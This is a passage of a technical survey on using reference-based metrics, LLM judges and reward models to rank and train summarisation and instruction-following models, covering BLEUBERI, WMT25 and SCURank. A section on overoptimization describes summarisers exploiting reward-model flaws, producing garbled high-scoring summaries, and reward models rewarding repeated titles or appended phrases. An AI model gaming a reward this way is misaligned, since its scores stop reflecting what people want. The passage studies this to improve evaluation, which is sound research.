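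With references from five strong models, BLEU picked the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Picking the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. Chang and colleagues also tried two reference-free reward models, which learn from human preferences to score an answer given only the prompt. The one with 8 billion parameters agreed with users 76.7% of the time. For the one with 27 billion, *BLEUBERI* reports 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section.

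If the preferred answer counts as 1 and the other as 0, recovery is 48% for BLEU, 51% or 55% for the larger reward model, and 30% for length. Chang and colleagues excluded prompts where users had declared a tie, so the remaining choices were probably easier than usual.

Which model wrote the reference mattered more than how many references were used. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, and using five added at most about two points. A reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which was worse than choosing by length.

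Long references also did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave only 69.5% agreement. This may be because BLEU penalizes answers shorter than the reference. With a reference that long, an answer 10% longer than its rival gets a 50% higher brevity factor, so length can outweigh content. With Claude's references, about 1.6 times as long as the answers, the advantage is 16%. Another explanation, from Chang and colleagues, is that the many unmatched phrases in a long reference hide the differences between the answers.

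BLEU was weakest on maths and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, which suggests that their errors differ.

### Giving the reference to a judge

An LLM judge can use a reference without requiring an answer to match its wording. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences when choosing between two answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. The table shows average accuracy across five datasets and accuracy on InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to specific instructions.

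| Information and instructions for the judge | All five datasets | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| Older prompt, judge's own answer as reference | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| Older prompt, GPT-4o reference | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| New prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| New prompt, choose the answer more like the reference | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| New prompt, use the reference to check quality and facts | 79.1% | 74.5% |

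A reference added less than two points with the older prompt but 5.4 points with the new one, which explained how to use it. On InstruSum, the gain was 3.5 points. The judge was less accurate when told simply to choose the answer more like the reference than when told to use the reference as evidence. A good answer can differ from a good reference, and the second instruction allows for this.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral-7B but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, and it fell slightly for Qwen2.5-14B. A reference helps mainly by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks. In a smaller test, Shi and colleagues found that human-edited references also helped the strongest judges.

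A judge's own answer is an easy substitute for a reference, but it contains the judge's mistakes. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that using it as the reference raised the correlation between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them by an average of 0.35. The method therefore does little for a judge that cannot produce the right answer.

### Training with references as the standard

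Both groups then used these scores to train models. Chang and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained it to favour the answers that scored above the average of the eight. They used 5,000 prompts on which the model's initial answers had low BLEU scores. People wrote some of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

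| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

As a training reward, BLEU came close to the reward model for the larger Qwen model, trailed it for the smaller one and slightly beat it for Llama. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains did not come from the training procedure alone.

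Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which training method had produced each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the answer trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%. The BLEU-trained model also made better-supported factual claims on two of three datasets, according to an automatic metric.

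Shi and colleagues compared more kinds of scorers. They first trained two models to imitate answers from DeepSeek-V3, which had written references for 60,000 instructions at a cost of about $40. Each model then wrote five answers per instruction, a scorer picked the best and worst, and further training taught the model to prefer the best. In the rows with an LLM judge, the model judged its own answers. The benchmarks are AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH), which both use language models as graders.

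| Scorer | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE with reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore with reference | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| LLM judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| LLM judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

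The judge beat ROUGE in all four columns even though only ROUGE used a reference, so a good reference did not make up for ROUGE's crude method of comparison. Giving the judge the reference raised scores by a further 2.3 to 5.6 points. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with ArmoRM, or better.

Relative to the reward models, ROUGE did much worse in Shi and colleagues' experiment than BLEU did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Shi and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate the references, so they had less to learn from more pressure to match the references' wording. Chang and colleagues applied BLEU to models that, except for Llama, had not yet trained on those references in this way.

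The benchmarks may also exaggerate the benefit of references. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so the graders apparently rate its answers highly, and a judge that sees those answers can steer the model towards them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote weaker references for the Llama model, the judge with references beat the one without by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

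### Professional references in translation

Translation offers a test with more consistent references. For WMT25, the 2025 edition of the annual translation competition, professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how 48 metrics and judges scored output from about 20 translation systems per language pair.

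Strong LLM judges were best at ranking whole systems. But three older reference-based metrics, BERTScore, the similar YiSi-1, and chrF, did best at comparing translations of the same passage, which is what a reranker does. They even beat trained metrics that had been strong in recent years.

Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The choice of passages may have contributed. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Large differences in wording make translations easier to distinguish with metrics such as chrF.

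## What happens when selection is stronger or feeds training

A metric that chooses well among four candidates may choose badly among hundreds. The larger pool contains better candidates but also more whose scores overstate their quality, and the program returns whichever scores highest. Training on a metric's choices can do more damage, because the model learns to write the kind of text the metric overrates.

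### Why a higher score can mean a worse summary

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separate several kinds of error. The mildest is random noise that does not depend on quality. If noise and quality are both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so enlarging the pool always helps, as in the normal model of selection.

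Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring candidates. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because its training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. This does little harm in a pool of four answers of similar length. In a pool of hundreds, the selector can find an answer that far exceeds the length of any in the training data, at which point the extra length has stopped improving it.

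### ROUGE against a reward model, with people as graders

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested strong selection on summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries and trained reward models to predict which summary a person would prefer. These models use only the post and the summary, so they are reference-free metrics.

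The experiment used either ROUGE or one of three reward models to choose among up to 2,048 candidates from a summariser with 1.3 billion parameters, and people judged the chosen summaries. Summaries chosen with ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller number of candidates than those chosen with any of the reward models, and their best preference rate was substantially lower. After that peak, they got worse much faster. Unlike the human tests of SummScore and SummaReranker, this experiment compares a reference-free selector with ROUGE on samples from the same summariser.

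Part of ROUGE's disadvantage may come from its references, which were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by how often people preferred a summary to the user's own, so a perfect imitation would win only half the time. But this limit cannot explain why quality fell after the peak. The 1.3-billion-parameter model probably started below 50%, because a summariser ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, won just 43% of its comparisons. If higher ROUGE scores had brought the smaller model's summaries closer to the references in quality, its win rate should have risen.

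The reward models also had an advantage, because their training data included comparisons of summaries that earlier reward models had picked from as many as 512 candidates. People had therefore already labelled some of the mistakes that appear under strong selection.

The reward models still had weaknesses that a large enough pool could expose. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. In 42% of tests, the same model also scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even on a forum where users tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice.

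### A formula for the rise and fall

Human judgments of thousands of selected texts are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used each smaller model to choose among answers to general instructions and graded the choices with the large model.

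To measure how strong the selection was, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the selected answers differ in distribution from the generator's ordinary output. For best-of-*N* it depends only on *N*:

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

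The first term, α*d*, is the benefit of choosing high scorers. It grows roughly as predicted by the normal model of selection, in which the expected maximum of *N* draws is about 1.3*d* for pools of 4 to 1,000. The second term, β*d*², is the loss from overrated candidates, and it grows faster. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table shows a hypothetical metric with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
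|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With this metric, choosing among 60,000 candidates is hardly better than choosing among four.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could be stronger before quality fell. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were already better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence.

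The grader was also a reward model, and the smaller models learned from its preferences, which lacked the inconsistency of human labels. The experiment therefore shows how far a metric can diverge from the standard it was trained on, but not how far that standard differs from what people want.

Divergence grows slowly with *N*, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concludes that best-of-*N* suits only small amounts of optimisation. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall, and best-of-*N* would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that divergence. The two methods are not equivalent at the same divergence, because reinforcement learning also changes the output in ways that do not affect the score. Even so, a pool of 40 candidates has a divergence of only 2.7, so a developer with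 a good reward model may never select strongly enough for true quality to fall. The ROUGE results show that quality can start to fall sooner with a weak metric.

### LLM judges with up to 40 candidates

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no decline when LLM judges chose among up to 40 answers. Two generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 using criteria written for the question it answered. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answers.

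The chosen answer beat a single response in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and pool size. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. The normal model predicts a gain of 16.4 points with 40 candidates if the judges' within-input correlation with the grader stays constant, so these judges were no less reliable in larger pools.

The grader used the same criteria as the judges, and GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same model family. An answer that met the criteria only superficially could have misled both the grader and the judges. No one has tested whether doctors or scientists would also have preferred the chosen answers, or whether the gain would keep growing with hundreds of candidates. The criteria also gave the judges much of the help a reference provides, so a judge with only a document and a summary might do worse.

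Using a judge more often did not always help. In a version of beam search, the judge scored unfinished answers at each step and the generator continued only the best ones. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the science questions averaged 55.1 without this search and between 40.5 and 54.8 with it, although its medical answers usually improved. Zhang and colleagues found that wider searches did better in every setting, so too much selection does not seem to have caused the losses. One possible reason for them is that unfinished answers are harder to judge.

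### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop early by using fewer candidates. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for diverging from the original model, but Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early and did not improve the quality they could reach at a given divergence.

The number of candidates a metric can choose among before quality starts to fall depends on how much training data the metric had. Aouad and colleagues therefore treat the divergence at which quality peaks as a function of *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the metric. Their ceiling on the expected gain, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)), has the same form as a standard upper limit on what a perfect selector can gain from *N* candidates, σ√(2 ln *N*). With 10,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.01, the two are equal at *N* = 201. In their model, the expected gain from a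 metric with that much training data cannot exceed the limit for a perfect choice among about 200 candidates, however many it scores.

Another approach is to combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tests ways of doing this on dialogue, summary quality and whether the source supports a summary. Taking the median score, for example, prevents one model's inflated score from deciding the choice. The reward models can differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, or also in the seed used for pretraining. Either way, as with averaging in MBR, combining them cannot remove an error that most of them share.

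Developers can also collect new human labels for the texts that selection favours, as Stiennon and colleagues did. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a total training distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises final quality by β*d* ln *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New labels reduce only the losses that β describes, and random noise still wastes part of the selection.

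### When a metric's choices become training data

Selection can only return outputs the generator has already written, but training changes what the generator writes, so its next candidates may be of a kind that the metric judges less well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning. A 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. After too much training against the reward model, the summary of his question began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and soon included swear words.

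Moderate training was much more successful. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. But improving the summaries made it harder to choose among them. The table shows how often each method agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same temperature, as they would in a candidate pool.

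| Method | 1.3B, imitation only | 6.7B, imitation only | 6.7B, human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Amount copied from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE was no better than guessing at predicting which summaries labellers preferred once the model that wrote them had been trained with human feedback. Labellers also agreed less with one another about these summaries, which were probably closer in quality, but the reward model could still distinguish them somewhat. Even before that training, ROUGE did no better than counting copied text. If preferences and scores are jointly normal, agreement of 57.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 with one labeller's preferences, and agreement of 70.8% to a correlation of 0.61.

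The reward model's advantage held on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. For summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for ROUGE and 62.4% for length.

A metric used in training also needs to give the candidates different scores. Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on groups of eight answers, rewarding each answer according to how its score compared with the others in the group. If all eight scores are the same, the model learns nothing from that group. Letting the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, reduced ties in all eight settings. The 0-to-10 ratings also produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight in which GPT-OSS-20B was the judge.

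This happened even though, by Zhang and colleagues' measure, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. The measure gives partial credit for near misses on the 10-point scale, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests developers should not choose a training metric by accuracy alone.

SummScore's self-training experiments showed that source-based scores can improve a generator, and BLEUBERI showed the same for reference-based scores. Neither compared many selection metrics on the same set of summaries.

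### SCURank and its rivals

Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, made such a comparison. They used several metrics to rank the same summaries and trained BART on each ranking. Their own metric, SCURank, scores a summary by how many of its facts also appear in the other candidates. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits each summary into short statements of a single fact, or summary content units.
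2. An encoder turns each statement into a vector, and a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups statements with similar meanings. HDBSCAN decides how many clusters there are, and a statement that matches no other forms its own cluster.
3. Each statement earns the size of its cluster, and the summary's score is the total divided by the square root of its length in tokens:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{length}(y)}}\sum_{u \in y} |C(u)|$$

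Here *C*(*u*) is the cluster that contains statement *u*. Without the division, longer summaries tended to win (Kendall's τ with length was 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail). Dividing by the full length favoured shorter ones (−0.14), and dividing by its square root reduced the correlation to 0.13.

Suppose the first step finds three facts in each of the original bridge summaries. All three summaries report the closure and the damage, so those facts earn 3 points each. The third fact differs (Monday in A, two weeks in B and six weeks in C) and earns 1 point, so every summary totals 7. If each word counts as one token, the final scores are 2.02 for A, 2.33 for B and 1.87 for C. B wins because it is the shortest, even though it gives the wrong duration. SCURank needs no gold reference, but like MBR it does not check the source.

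Wang and colleagues compared it with metrics including ROUGE, BERTScore, the reference-free metric BLANC, and GPTRank, which prompts a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to rank all the candidates and explain its ranking. They do not specify which summary ROUGE and BERTScore used as the reference when the candidates came from nine models.

Wang and colleagues first trained BART to imitate about 10,000 summaries from GPT models. They then trained it on 1,000 articles with nine summaries each, using BRIO's method of teaching a model to give higher-ranked summaries a higher probability. In one set, the nine summaries came from nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. In another, a single model wrote all nine. In the "no ranking" control, they trained BART to imitate all nine summaries equally.

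The table shows ROUGE-1 scores measured against summaries written by freelance writers, with the standard deviation across five training runs for CNN/DailyMail and ten for XSum.

| Ranking | CNN/DailyMail, nine models | CNN/DailyMail, one model | XSum, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 ± 0.83 | 42.3 ± 0.11 | 45.3 ± 0.11 |
| ROUGE | 43.2 ± 0.23 | 43.3 ± 0.56 | 43.9 ± 1.05 |
| BERTScore | 43.9 ± 0.59 | 43.4 ± 0.55 | 44.0 ± 1.04 |
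| BLANC | 44.1 ± 0.54 | 43.9 ± 0.68 | 44.3 ± 0.52 |
| GPTRank | 43.8 ± 1.12 | 43.0 ± 0.35 | 44.2 ± 1.67 |
| SCURank | 44.8 ± 0.28 | 44.3 ± 0.87 | 45.4 ± 0.26 |

SCURank had the highest average in every column, but some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On CNN/DailyMail with nine models, its lead was 1.6 points over ROUGE ranking (standard error about 0.2) and 1.0 over no ranking (standard error 0.4). BLANC's lead over no ranking was only 0.3, also with a standard error of 0.4, so it could easily be chance.

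On XSum, ranking the candidates with SCURank did no better than leaving them unranked, and ranking with the other four metrics did worse. Ranking helped most when one model had written all the candidates, and in that case even ranking by ROUGE added a full point. With nine strong models, imitating all of their summaries already worked well.

These standard errors reflect only differences between runs. The test sets contained 54 CNN/DailyMail articles and 53 from XSum, and other articles might have changed the order of the methods. The order also depended on the grading metric. With nine models on CNN/DailyMail, BART trained without ranking scored highest on BLEURT (53.3, compared with 51.7 for SCURank). On XSum, ROUGE ranking did best on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

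For an article about the Hainan gibbon, the choice of reference changed which model scored higher. Against one freelancer's summary, the SCURank-trained model's output had a ROUGE-1 of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the model trained without ranking. Against another freelancer's summary, the scores were 0.40 and 0.54. Wang and colleagues kept each output's highest score across the references, so the model trained without ranking scored higher overall on this article.

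The rankings also affected how much BART copied. With nine models on CNN/DailyMail, density (the average length of the copied passages) was 16.3 after ROUGE ranking, 7.6 after BLANC, 6.7 after SCURank and 6.0 after GPTRank. The freelancers' summaries had a density of 2.1.

GPTRank's rankings depended heavily on the order in which GPT-4o-mini received the candidates. Repeated rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.77 when the order stayed the same but only 0.17 when Wang and colleagues shuffled it. SCURank, which never compares whole summaries directly, had a τ of 0.66.

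Three crowdworkers per article compared summaries from models trained with SCURank and GPTRank on 30 articles from each dataset. They rated SCURank's summaries higher on faithfulness, conciseness and completeness, and the gain in completeness was statistically significant on both datasets. On XSum, they preferred SCURank's summary for 12 articles and GPTRank's for six, with 12 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. Three LLM judges also favoured SCURank, but they were instructed to look for rich and important information, which SCURank is designed to reward. The crowdworkers did not see summaries from the models trained with ROUGE, BERTScore or BLANC, so SCURank can be compared with those metrics only on automatic scores.
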